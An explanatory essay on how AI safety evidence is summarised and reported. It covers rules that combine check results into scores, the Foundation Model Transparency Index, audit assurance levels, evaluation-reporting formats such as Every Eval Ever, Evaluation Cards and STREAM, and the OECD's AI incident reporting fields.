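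However, readers can learn little from the flags about how serious a mistake was. A company that overstated its profit by half would give the same answer to the first question as one that made a much smaller error. "True" for the second means only that the company carried out an analysis, so readers can't tell from it whether any executive had to return money.

According to the SEC's 2024 guide, breaking these rules produces only a warning. The agency is stricter elsewhere, suspending filings over errors in fee exhibits and treating many inconsistencies in closed-end funds' registration forms as errors. It could enforce the restatement flags the same way, but a company that had corrected an error could still enter "false" and pass.

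XBRL makes such false answers easier to look for because it labels every figure with the period it covers. A program could compare the 2025 profit in a company's original accounts with the 2025 profit shown for comparison in the next year's accounts. If the two differed and the company had answered "false", an investigator would have a reason to read the footnotes. The change might be innocent if, for example, the company had adopted a new accounting standard or regrouped its businesses. The program would also miss errors that the company had never corrected.

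## How separate answers are combined into an assurance level

A reader deciding whether to trust an AI system often wants one grade rather than dozens of answers. A *roll-up rule* combines the answers into a single score, grade or level. Two rules can produce very different results from the same answers, depending largely on how they handle blanks and failures.

### Ten checks

Suppose the chatbot company's form lists ten safety checks. Six entries are "passed", one is "failed" and three are blank.

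| Rule | Result | Result if the company deletes the failed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore blanks | 86% (6 of 7) | 100% (6 of 6) |
| Count blanks as failures | 60% (6 of 10) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Count blanks as passes | 90% (9 of 10) | 100% (10 of 10) |
| Report the lowest result, ignoring blanks | Failed | Passed |
| Report the range | 60% to 90% | 60% to 100% |

If the entries are true and all ten checks apply to the system, it would pass between 60% and 90% of them. The company can't honestly claim anything more precise, because any single percentage includes a guess about the blanks.

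Ignoring the blanks means assuming that the three missing checks would go as well as the other seven. That would be reasonable if someone had lost three records at random. But a company that leaves out the checks it expects to fail gets a better score for doing so.

Counting blanks as failures removes that advantage, but the company still gains nothing by admitting a failure, since leaving the entry blank also gives it 60%. It can also reach 90% by typing "passed" beside three checks that nobody carried out, so someone needs to verify the entries. Counting blanks as passes is worse, because an empty form would score 100%.

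Under a lowest-score rule, a company can't hide a failure behind many easy passes. But one failure produces the same result as seven, so the rule gives a company no reason to fix its other problems if it can't fix the worst one. The rule also needs a separate result for blanks, such as "incomplete", or the company can delete the failing answer.

Knowing why an entry is blank can narrow the range. If two of the three checks were "not applicable" and the third was "not tested", eight checks remain and the range is 75% to 88%. Even then, the percentage doesn't show which check failed. A system that passed six trivial checks but failed the malware check would get the same score as one that failed only a trivial check.

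Designers of AI reports face these choices whenever they publish a total. Examples are the grades in STREAM and the completeness score in Evaluation Cards, which are both formats for reporting AI evaluations.

### Giving no credit for undisclosed items

Leaving an item blank lowers a company's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose how much energy they used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average of 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

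An answer gets credit only if it is informative enough. For instance, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. In the 2024 edition, part of the new information companies published was simply that they did not use human labour to create training data.

Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and Wan and colleagues gathered information on the other six with help from AI agents. The three highest scorers all wrote their own reports, while none of the three lowest did. Wan and colleagues say that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. A low score may therefore partly reflect published information that nobody found, although the researchers did give companies a chance to clarify their practices.

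Changes to the form also make it harder to interpret the fall in the average from 58 in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition updated the indicators and set a higher bar for several of them. The new edition also added four companies, including the two lowest scorers. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

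The total doesn't show which information is missing. Only five of the 100 indicators are in the group on risks, so a company could disclose nothing on those five and still score 95. The index measures openness, so a developer that publishes alarming test results in full would earn more credit than one that keeps reassuring results private.

### When the worst grade decides

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lowest-score rule with a separate rating for missing information. Its prototype framework is for outside experts who assess an AI system and the work behind it. The framework divides that work into five stages, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use, and divides the stages into 41 subcategories.

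The assessor gives each subcategory one grade for the process the team followed and another for the outcome, which makes 82 grades in all. Interviews provide evidence about the process, and material such as data, code and test results provides evidence about the outcome. Each grade is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The rules then turn the grades into a rating for each stage:

| What the assessor finds in the stage | Rating |
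|---|---|
| Lack of access prevents at least one grade | 1: inadequate access |
| Full access, but at least one Lagging grade | 2: falls short of baseline expectations |
| No Lagging grades, but at least one Basic | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Every grade is Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4: meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards |

The whole system gets the rating of its lowest stage. The rules are somewhat unclear about whether one poor grade is enough or whether a subcategory's process and outcome must both be poor. One must be enough, because otherwise a subcategory with a Lagging process and an Intermediate outcome might not fit any of the rules.

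An assessor might apply these rules to the chatbot company as follows:

| Stage | Worst finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem definition | Intermediate | 4 |
| Data | Basic | 3 |
| Statistical modelling | Intermediate | 4 |
| Testing and validation | Lagging | 2 |
| Deployment and monitoring | No grade for one outcome, because the company withheld its monitoring logs | 1 |

The testing stage is graded Lagging because its 50 blunt requests were not designed to test how people would attack the chatbot in practice. The system's overall rating is 1. If the company hands over its logs and they earn at least a Basic grade, the overall rating rises to 2. A rating of 3 would also require raising the testing grade to Basic. Averaging the initial grades for the five stages would have given 2.8 and hidden both the missing logs and the weak testing.

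Putting inadequate access at the bottom gives the company a reason to open its records if readers look at the number. Readers who look at the words may think "lack of compliance" is worse, because it sounds like a failure while "inadequate access" sounds like a paperwork problem. A company with something to hide might then prefer a 1 for inadequate access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which would make refusing less attractive.

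The top rating can also sound better than the grades behind it. A system with 82 Intermediate grades and no Industry-Leading ones gets a 4 and is described as meeting state-of-the-art standards. Kim and colleagues count both grades as reflecting best practice, but they describe an Intermediate process for fitting a system into an organisation as still having some room for improvement.

Lowest-score rules also magnify an assessor's mistakes. Suppose a system deserves a 4, but the assessor wrongly gives a Lagging grade 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in 82 grades is 56% (1 − 0.99⁸²), so the system would probably end up with a 2. With ten grades, the chance would be about 10%. A longer form therefore tends to produce lower ratings even when the systems are no worse.

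The framework's report template includes a grid of all the subcategory grades and recommendations for the weak ones. Readers of the whole report can therefore see whether a rating of 2 came from one Lagging grade or forty, which they couldn't tell from a catalogue that lists only the rating.

### What the early tests covered

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had already withdrawn the tool. The other was a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people.

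In the interviews, a designer of the tagging tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing system wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to get concrete information.

The researchers did not collect evidence of outcomes, such as the data or the models' recorded performance. Under a strict reading, their rules would give both systems a 1, although "inadequate access" would be misleading if nobody had asked for the evidence. The paper's findings include no rating for either system, so the pilots mainly tested the interviews and provide little evidence about the roll-up rule.

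Six experts also commented on the framework after a short presentation. Most thought it was sound, but three said that assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements could lead to errors, and one of them warned that the errors could be "quite severe". The next useful test would be to have two teams grade the same system separately. Because one grade can easily change the overall rating, the teams might reach different results even if they largely agreed on individual grades.

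### Four levels of confidence

Kim's scale combines whether the assessor saw enough to judge the system with how well the system did. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose cover only a version of the first. They measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whatever it is.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What an audit can detect | What it can't detect |
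|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, and limited internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
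| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

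The levels differ most in how far auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, they take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a well-resourced company is trying hard to cheat.

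Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed new technology and organisations.

The table describes what the paper expects auditors to find, but nobody yet knows how often they would find it. An invented example shows why the differences matter. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious hidden problem, short audits find 30% of such problems, deep audits find 90%, and neither raises false alarms. Short audits would give 94 companies clean reports, and 14 of those (15%) would still have the problem, compared with 2 of the 82 companies (2.4%) with clean reports after deep audits.

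Evidence of a problem doesn't depend on the assurance level in the same way. If an auditor gets a chatbot to write working attack code during a three-week AAL-1 audit, the chatbot can write attack code, and two more years of auditing wouldn't change that. The label "limited assurance" could lead readers to discount a conclusive finding.

### One box for "level"

A high assurance level does not mean a high level of safety, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a short AAL-1 audit of one company finds no glaring problems, while a multiyear AAL-3 audit of another establishes that its safeguards don't work. A catalogue with a single "Assurance level" box would list the first company as 1 and the second as 3, and a buyer who assumed that higher is better would choose the second.

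Brundage and colleagues say an audit can find with high assurance that safeguards are very poor. Most of their examples are favourable, though, because companies may be able to fix problems before an auditor publishes the results. If most published audits are also favourable, readers will get even more used to treating the assurance level as a safety score.

The number is also ambiguous without the name of the scale. A 1 from Kim's framework means the assessor couldn't complete the evaluation, whereas AAL-1 means the auditor completed a limited one. Even the name may be ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues learned late in their work that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and security specialists use AAL for "Authenticator Assurance Level".

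A better form would require the conclusion and the level in separate fields, and would identify the system, its version and the date. The version matters because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change.

An audit may also fit different levels on different criteria. If it lasts a year but the auditor only tests the model from outside, it fits AAL-2 for duration and AAL-1 for access. A company would naturally advertise AAL-2. Labelling the audit by the lowest level it fits would be safer, since extra months of the same tests can't reveal what the company's staff do.

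### Audits so far

Brundage and colleagues say that some recent assessments of leading AI systems had already reached AAL-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also describes plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a think tank that promotes auditing of the most advanced AI. But how much a level tells readers depends on how far people agree about what it requires. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit in September 2026.

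Experts also disagree about what counts as good access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A form that records access as a list of documents could make an audit look more thorough than it was.

Redaction can also leave readers with less reason for confidence than an audit's assurance level suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards distrust that arrangement. Even if Anthropic used the right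 fairly, the level would describe the confidence of auditors who had seen everything, while readers would see only the redacted version.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. As Stan lists it, the commitment is to "hire an external auditor", which a company could do with either a three-week test or a multiyear investigation.

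### Where a rating starts

Medical researchers also rate their confidence in a finding separately from the finding itself, so evidence that a drug does nothing can be rated as high certainty. Many use GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low.

Under GRADE's traditional rules, the rating starts at high for randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments at random, and at low for observational studies, in which they record what happens without assigning treatments. Assessors then lower the rating for problems such as badly run studies, conflicting results, too little data or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

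The starting level works like a default value, because it becomes the final rating unless the assessor finds a reason to change it. A trial with one serious problem typically ends at moderate, while a well-run observational study of a modest effect may end at low without any comparable problem. The low rating may be right, since patients who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't, but it follows from the starting level rather than from the assessor's own judgement about that difference.

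Under GRADE guidance from 2019, observational evidence can instead start at "high" if assessors use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in such studies. According to the guidance, they will usually then lower the rating by two levels because the patient groups may not be comparable. A careful assessor would therefore often reach "low" from either starting point. An assessor who didn't lower the rating would end at "high" under the newer method and "low" under the older one.

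This reasoning shows how the starting point can affect a rating, but not how often it does. Comparing published ratings of trials and observational studies wouldn't show that either, because the evidence itself differs. Researchers would need to give similar panels the same studies with different starting points and compare their final ratings.

A form for AI audits could have the same weakness if it started every outside audit at "high confidence" and had assessors subtract one level each for short duration, poor access and heavy reliance on the company's statements. An audit with all three problems should end at "very low", but it would stay at "high" if the assessor left the adjustments blank. If the form started at "very low" and had assessors add levels, blanks would leave a strong audit rated too low. Either way, the form could prevent blanks by requiring an answer for every adjustment,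 even if that answer is "no change".

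## Reporting formats for AI evaluations

People who record an AI test result often don't know exactly how the tester ran the test, and the details can change the score. Meta's language model LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a format that accepts results even when such details are missing. Evaluation Cards, a website that draws on the same data, shows which details are missing. A third format, STREAM, grades developers' reports on how much they explain.

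### Accepting incomplete records

Every Eval Ever is a reporting format and a public database. In May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Contributors had gathered these results from research papers, leaderboards and the logs of testing software. The format has few required fields because its designers wanted to include results that a stricter format would exclude.

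| Part of the record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Record | Version of the format, an identifier, and the time someone created the record |
| Source | Whether the result comes from a document or a test run, which organisation provided it, and how the evaluator is related to the model |
| Testing software | Name and version, though the version may be "unknown" |
| Model | Name and standard identifier |
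| Each result | Name of the evaluation, its dataset, the score, and whether a lower score is better |

Everything else is optional, including the date of the test and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The name of the measure is also optional, though a score can be hard to interpret without it. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if its total error is averaged over tokens (words or fragments of words), but 8.79 if the same error is averaged over words. A record could meet the requirements without stating which of the two it contains.

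If nobody knows a setting, the record omits it instead of assuming a typical value. This prevents the false claims that a default can create, but readers can't tell why the setting is missing. The tester may not have saved it, or the person who copied the result may have missed it. The records are also inconsistent in how they show missing information. About 81% of results don't name the service that ran the model, and another 18% list it as "unknown".

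The requirements may also be less strict in practice than on paper. The format requires the name of the testing software, but in an example from Batzner and colleagues, the database accepts a record without it and only issues a warning. ClinicalTrials.gov does the same with some of its required fields.

The table shows how often the records include some of the most useful information. Each figure is an average across 31 sources, such as leaderboards and testing programs, weighted equally.

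| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Identifier for the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |
| Size of the model | 3% |
| Model's licence | 3% |

The 23% for temperature is an average that counts every source equally, so it can differ greatly from the share of individual results that give a temperature. Suppose one leaderboard supplies 99,000 results and never gives the temperature, while a small project supplies 1,000 and always does. The average across the two sources is 50%, but only 1% of the results have a temperature. In the actual data, the service that ran the model is given for 27% of results when every source counts equally, but for less than 2% of individual results.

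### Showing readers the gaps

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results from Every Eval Ever with information about the models and about *benchmarks*, the standard tests used to compare them. For each result, its website shows who reported it, whether other sources got a similar score, and whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test. It also shows how fully the benchmark is documented. It gives no letter grades or pass marks and does not rank anyone on completeness.

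The completeness score covers 28 fields. A simple field scores 1 if it has an entry and 0 if it doesn't. A field with several parts scores the share that are filled, so two parts out of four earn 0.5. The total is the plain average:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

A benchmark with 18 filled fields, four half-filled and six blank would score 20/28, or 71%. Every field has equal weight, so naming the benchmark's languages adds as much to the score as describing its limitations.

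Readers first see a summary in plain language. If basic settings are missing, it displays a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." To see which settings are missing, readers have to switch to the research view. The policy specialists the researchers interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical details. Pointing out that information is missing may also help readers who, like many people in the laboratory games, wouldn't have thought about it.

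However, the warning can overstate what is missing. In an ordinary test, the check behind it covers only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. A record that includes the exact prompt can still trigger the warning because it lacks a length limit. "Not documented" can also mean only that the information isn't in the database, so a careful evaluation can look worse than it was even if the tester published the information elsewhere.

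### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and 48,698 of them (96.5%) lacked at least one of the basic settings. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. For *agentic* tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps, often with tools, they also checked for the plan the model followed and the limits on its work, and both were missing every time.

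The audit also compared developers with third parties on the 180 model–benchmark pairs for which both had reported a result. Developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for third parties. Few pairs allow this comparison, because 98.2% of those in the collection had results from only one party.

In 94 of 181 groups of comparable scores from different organisations (52%), the scores were more than five points apart on a 100-point scale. GPT-5's score on a set of mathematics problems, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on the source. Some of these differences may come from how the website matches names. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, its software identified models correctly 98.3% of the time but benchmarks only 77.4% of the time. Reuel and colleagues also describe a gap between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama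 3.2" on a harder version of MMLU. This could have a similar cause, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes.

The completeness scores look even worse than the settings, mostly because most benchmarks did not yet have an automatically generated description. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Much of the benchmark information comes from descriptions that a separate program generates from papers and dataset pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Of the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. If the program described another 107 benchmarks equally well, the median would rise to about 93%, even if the benchmarks' creators published nothing new.

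A model's completeness score is the average for the benchmarks on which someone has tested it. GPT-5's score is roughly 55%, based on 64 benchmarks with a generated description and 54 without. If evaluators had used only the 64 with descriptions, the score would be 93%, even though the tests themselves would be no better documented. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers use the score to check their own reporting, but a developer could raise it just by choosing benchmarks that have descriptions. They also warn that developers might present a high score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only documentation.

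### Silence or copying

A field in these databases may be blank because the person who copied the result left it blank. Reuel and colleagues print one record with a score of 0.713 for GPT-4o on the harder version of MMLU. The score comes from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. The record gives no temperature and lists the software version and the service that ran the model as "unknown".

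HELM's software saves the temperature and the length limit in its run files, and Every Eval Ever has a converter that can read those files. But this record came from a summary file behind HELM's leaderboard. The testers probably knew the settings, and "unknown" means that whoever copied the record could not see them.

Copying on this scale is common. About 71% of the results in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. A program that collects scores from a paper's table could miss the settings, which may be in an appendix. The audit used a smaller collection of about 102,000 reported results, so the 71% doesn't necessarily apply to it. But many of its results came from leaderboards, and a leaderboard that tests every model the same way may also state its settings once, on a separate page from the scores.

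The comparison between developers and third parties is hard to interpret because "first party" records who ran the test, and someone else may have copied the score from the developer's announcement. When a third party uploads its software's logs, the settings are recorded automatically. The difference between 0.0% and 16.6% could therefore reflect secrecy, a difference in how the results reached the database, or both. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is true only if the other platform also missed what the sources stated elsewhere.

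Someone could answer much of this question by checking the developers' original documents for the two settings in each of the 180 pairs. This would take 30 hours at ten minutes per pair. If the documents gave a temperature for a third of the pairs, much of the apparent gap in reporting would come from settings that developers reported but that were not copied.

Conversion can also hide missing scores. When one of the converters finds no score for a question, it records a zero and marks the answer wrong. If a model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong, and the scores for another 10 are missing, someone who recalculates its accuracy from the converted file will get 80% instead of 89%. In a test that scores each harmful answer as 1, the same rule would turn missing scores into safe answers. The test's overall score comes from a different part of the log, so the error affects only people who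 reanalyse the results for individual questions.

Another converter uses the date it retrieved a result if it can't find the date of the test, so an old test could appear recent. Both rules conflict with the database's policy of omitting unknown settings.

Sometimes the source already contains a false zero. Batzner and colleagues compared HELM's official results with their own reruns of the same tests. On one reasoning test, the official file for the model Pythia contained empty answers, all scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced answers and scored low but above zero, so the official score had recorded a technical failure as a lack of ability.

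### Grading what developers explain

STREAM applies to the developer's own document, so it avoids most of these copying problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for model reports that describe benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

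For example, one STREAM criterion covers how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. A report earns half a point if it states how they prompted the model, how they generated its answers, and whether it had tools or other supporting software. The full point requires much more detail, including the temperature, the limits on time or length and, if possible, sample prompts. If STREAM covered malware, the engineer's "50 direct requests, no rewording, no tools" would earn at most half a point.

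Some criteria apply only to certain tests. A report must describe its human graders or its automatic grader, depending on which it used, but neither if the test is multiple choice. A report that compares the model with human experts must describe those experts, and one that doesn't must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. As a result, at most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a test with one kind of grader.

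STREAM can give developers as much credit for explaining why they skipped a step as for doing it. For example, a developer that never checked its automatic grader against human graders can still get the full point by briefly explaining why. This gives developers a reason to admit what they skipped, but it also lets a poor test score well. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because STREAM measures whether outsiders have enough information to judge a test. They warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

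Developers can keep dangerous details secret and still get credit if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. Information that appears only in another document earns no credit, even if that document is public, so a criterion can be marked unmet when the information is available elsewhere.

The formats treat the same omission quite differently:

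| What is missing | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature | Accepts the record without it | Warns the reader | Counts it against the full point for how testers prompted and ran the model |
| A detail the developer keeps secret | Accepts the record without it | Treats it like any other missing entry | Gives credit if an independent party confirms it |
| A detail published elsewhere | Includes it if someone adds it | Shows it if the source data contain it | Gives no credit |

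McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM hard to satisfy with vague text. They replaced broad questions with narrower ones, asking, for example, whether a report describes the question writers' experience rather than how the test was developed. Five people used a draft of STREAM to grade two model reports, and the designers clarified its wording in response. Graders still have to use judgement, so applying STREAM takes much longer than running a program that checks for blanks.

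### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades reflect reporting habits at the time rather than a failure to follow the standard.

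For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part, but no report came close to meeting that many for any single test. For its best-reported test, the Opus 4 report met or partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. The o3 report met or partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and only 8 of 22 for another, so reporting varied even within one company. The developers could have improved their reports by copying one another. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

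None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They didn't give example questions, full details of how the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues read the reports themselves and sent their grades to the companies for comment, so a faulty converter can't explain these gaps. The gaps support the audit's suggestion that developers say too little about how they test, although they come from only three reports. Overall, the graders had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

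The o3 report shows how a truthful entry can still mislead. On a virology test about solving problems in laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 appeared no better than the earlier o1. Both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

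A model that recognises one correct statement but misses the others passes in the easier format and fails in the harder one, so the harder format can reveal a difference between models. Both models may have reached the highest score possible in the easier format. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change.

OpenAI's report stated that it used the single-answer format, so a field for "answer format" would have been complete and correct. But few readers would have known that this format could hide an improvement. OpenAI couldn't have warned them that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method after the report came out. The report did clearly explain how OpenAI had changed another biology test from multiple choice to open answers.

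Human scores need the same care. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, which makes the results look much more concerning. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favours the model.

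### One record, field by field

A format for safety tests could combine the best parts of these designs. The chatbot company's record of its malware test might then look like this:

| Field | Engineer's entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.4, as released | Required |
| Difference from the released version | (field not shown) | Conditional: appears if the company tested another version |
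| Who ran the test | Developer's own staff | Required |
| Who filled in the record, and from what | The engineer, from the test log | Required |
| Requests, runs and successes | 50 requests, 1 run, 0 working programs | Required, as three numbers |
| Safeguards during the test | All on | Required |
| Method | Direct requests, no rewording | Required, but details may be "withheld" with a reason |
| Example request | One request, with technical details removed | Required, but may be "withheld" with a reason |
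| Temperature | Unknown: the log did not save it | Required, but "unknown" or "not applicable" allowed with a reason |
| Maximum answer length | 4,000 tokens | Same as temperature |
| Tools and supporting software | (field not shown) | Conditional: appears if the model could use tools |
| Result that would have counted as a failure | None set in advance | Required, but this answer is allowed |

The rule for temperature affects participation most. If a database required a temperature and a length limit for every result, it would exclude at least 95.6% of the results in the Evaluation Cards audit. Allowing "unknown" keeps those results, but it also makes it easy for reporters to avoid giving the actual values, much as companies that had to name their treatments could write "investigational drug" instead.

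"Unknown" would be more informative if the form offered a list of reasons, such as "the tester did not save it", "the source does not state it" and "the provider does not disclose it". Together with the field for who filled in the record, the reason would largely show whether an "unknown" came from the evaluator or from someone copying the results. A company could still hide a setting by falsely claiming that it was not logged, but an auditor could ask for the log. Any completeness score would have to count "unknown" separately, or entering it would raise the score.

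Settings take almost no effort to record during a test, because the software already has them. Recovering them later can mean running the test again, which Batzner and colleagues estimate costs about $1 for a benchmark of 1,000 short questions with a mid-priced model. One agentic test in their database cost $412. The engineer's 50 requests would be cheap to repeat, so under a strict format this record could reasonably be returned for another run with the settings saved.

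The field for tools should be conditional, because it would be a nuisance on a simple question-and-answer test but can matter as much as the model's name on an agentic one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on a test of reproducing scientific results with one piece of supporting software and 42.2% with another, so a record that named only the model could be used to support either score. The higher-scoring setup also cost about half as much to run.

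Developers mainly have reason to withhold the method and the example request. A detailed list of the tricks that worked on a chatbot would help attackers, and a published question could end up in a later model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest giving a single example with the sensitive parts removed, which reveals far less than the whole test. For details that stay secret, STREAM's independent confirmation works well for a large company with links to a government institute. A small developer may have no one to ask, so the format should also accept "withheld" without confirmation and show that it is unconfirmed. This engineer would have little reason to use that option, since 50 blunt requests contain no tricks worth hiding.

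Writing down in advance what would count as a failure takes a few minutes, but it limits the company's freedom. If the company had written "any working program" and the chatbot had then produced one, it would have had to explain why it released the model anyway. Developers may object that they judge risk from many tests together. Reed and colleagues propose that these developers publish the results that would worry them as a non-binding guide. A company that writes "None set in advance" keeps its freedom, but readers can see that it chose the standard afterwards.

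Most readers will see only a one- or two-line summary of the record, so the format should generate it from the required fields instead of letting the engineer type "passed". For this test, the summary would read: "Fifty direct requests produced no working malware. The developer's own staff ran the test once. The temperature was not saved."

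## Reporting forms for AI incidents

Gaps in an evaluation record give readers less reason to trust a good result, but gaps in an incident report can make a system look safer, because the report describes something that went wrong. If a company doesn't record how many people its chatbot harmed, or what caused the harm, the chatbot looks safer, and it looks safer still if nobody reports the incident.

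### What a low count can mean

Suppose chatbots A and B have each had 10 million conversations, and a regulator receives 3 incident reports about A and 30 about B. A actually caused 30 incidents, and people reported 10% of them. B caused 40, and people reported 75% of them. B looks ten times as dangerous, although its true incident rate is only a third higher. To see this, the regulator would have to know what share of each chatbot's incidents people reported.

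Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of incidents get reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. With coverage that high, a fall in reports probably means fewer collisions. AI incident reporting is unlikely to get close to 91%, because a person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.

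According to Wei and Heim, few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn from its mistakes and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Customers can also discourage reporting. If they avoid the company with the most reports, a company that looks hard for incidents loses business to one that doesn't.

### The OECD's 29 fields

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed an incident form that governments could share. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe starting with 88 candidate fields from four sources: the OECD's AI classification system; its product recall portal; its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which collects news stories about AI harms; and the independent AI Incident Database (AIID). They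 kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered important.

| Subject | Candidate fields | Fields kept | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the incident and report | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People affected and principles involved | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic setting | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 10 | 1 | 0 |
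| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| The system's task and autonomy | 5 | 2 | 0 |
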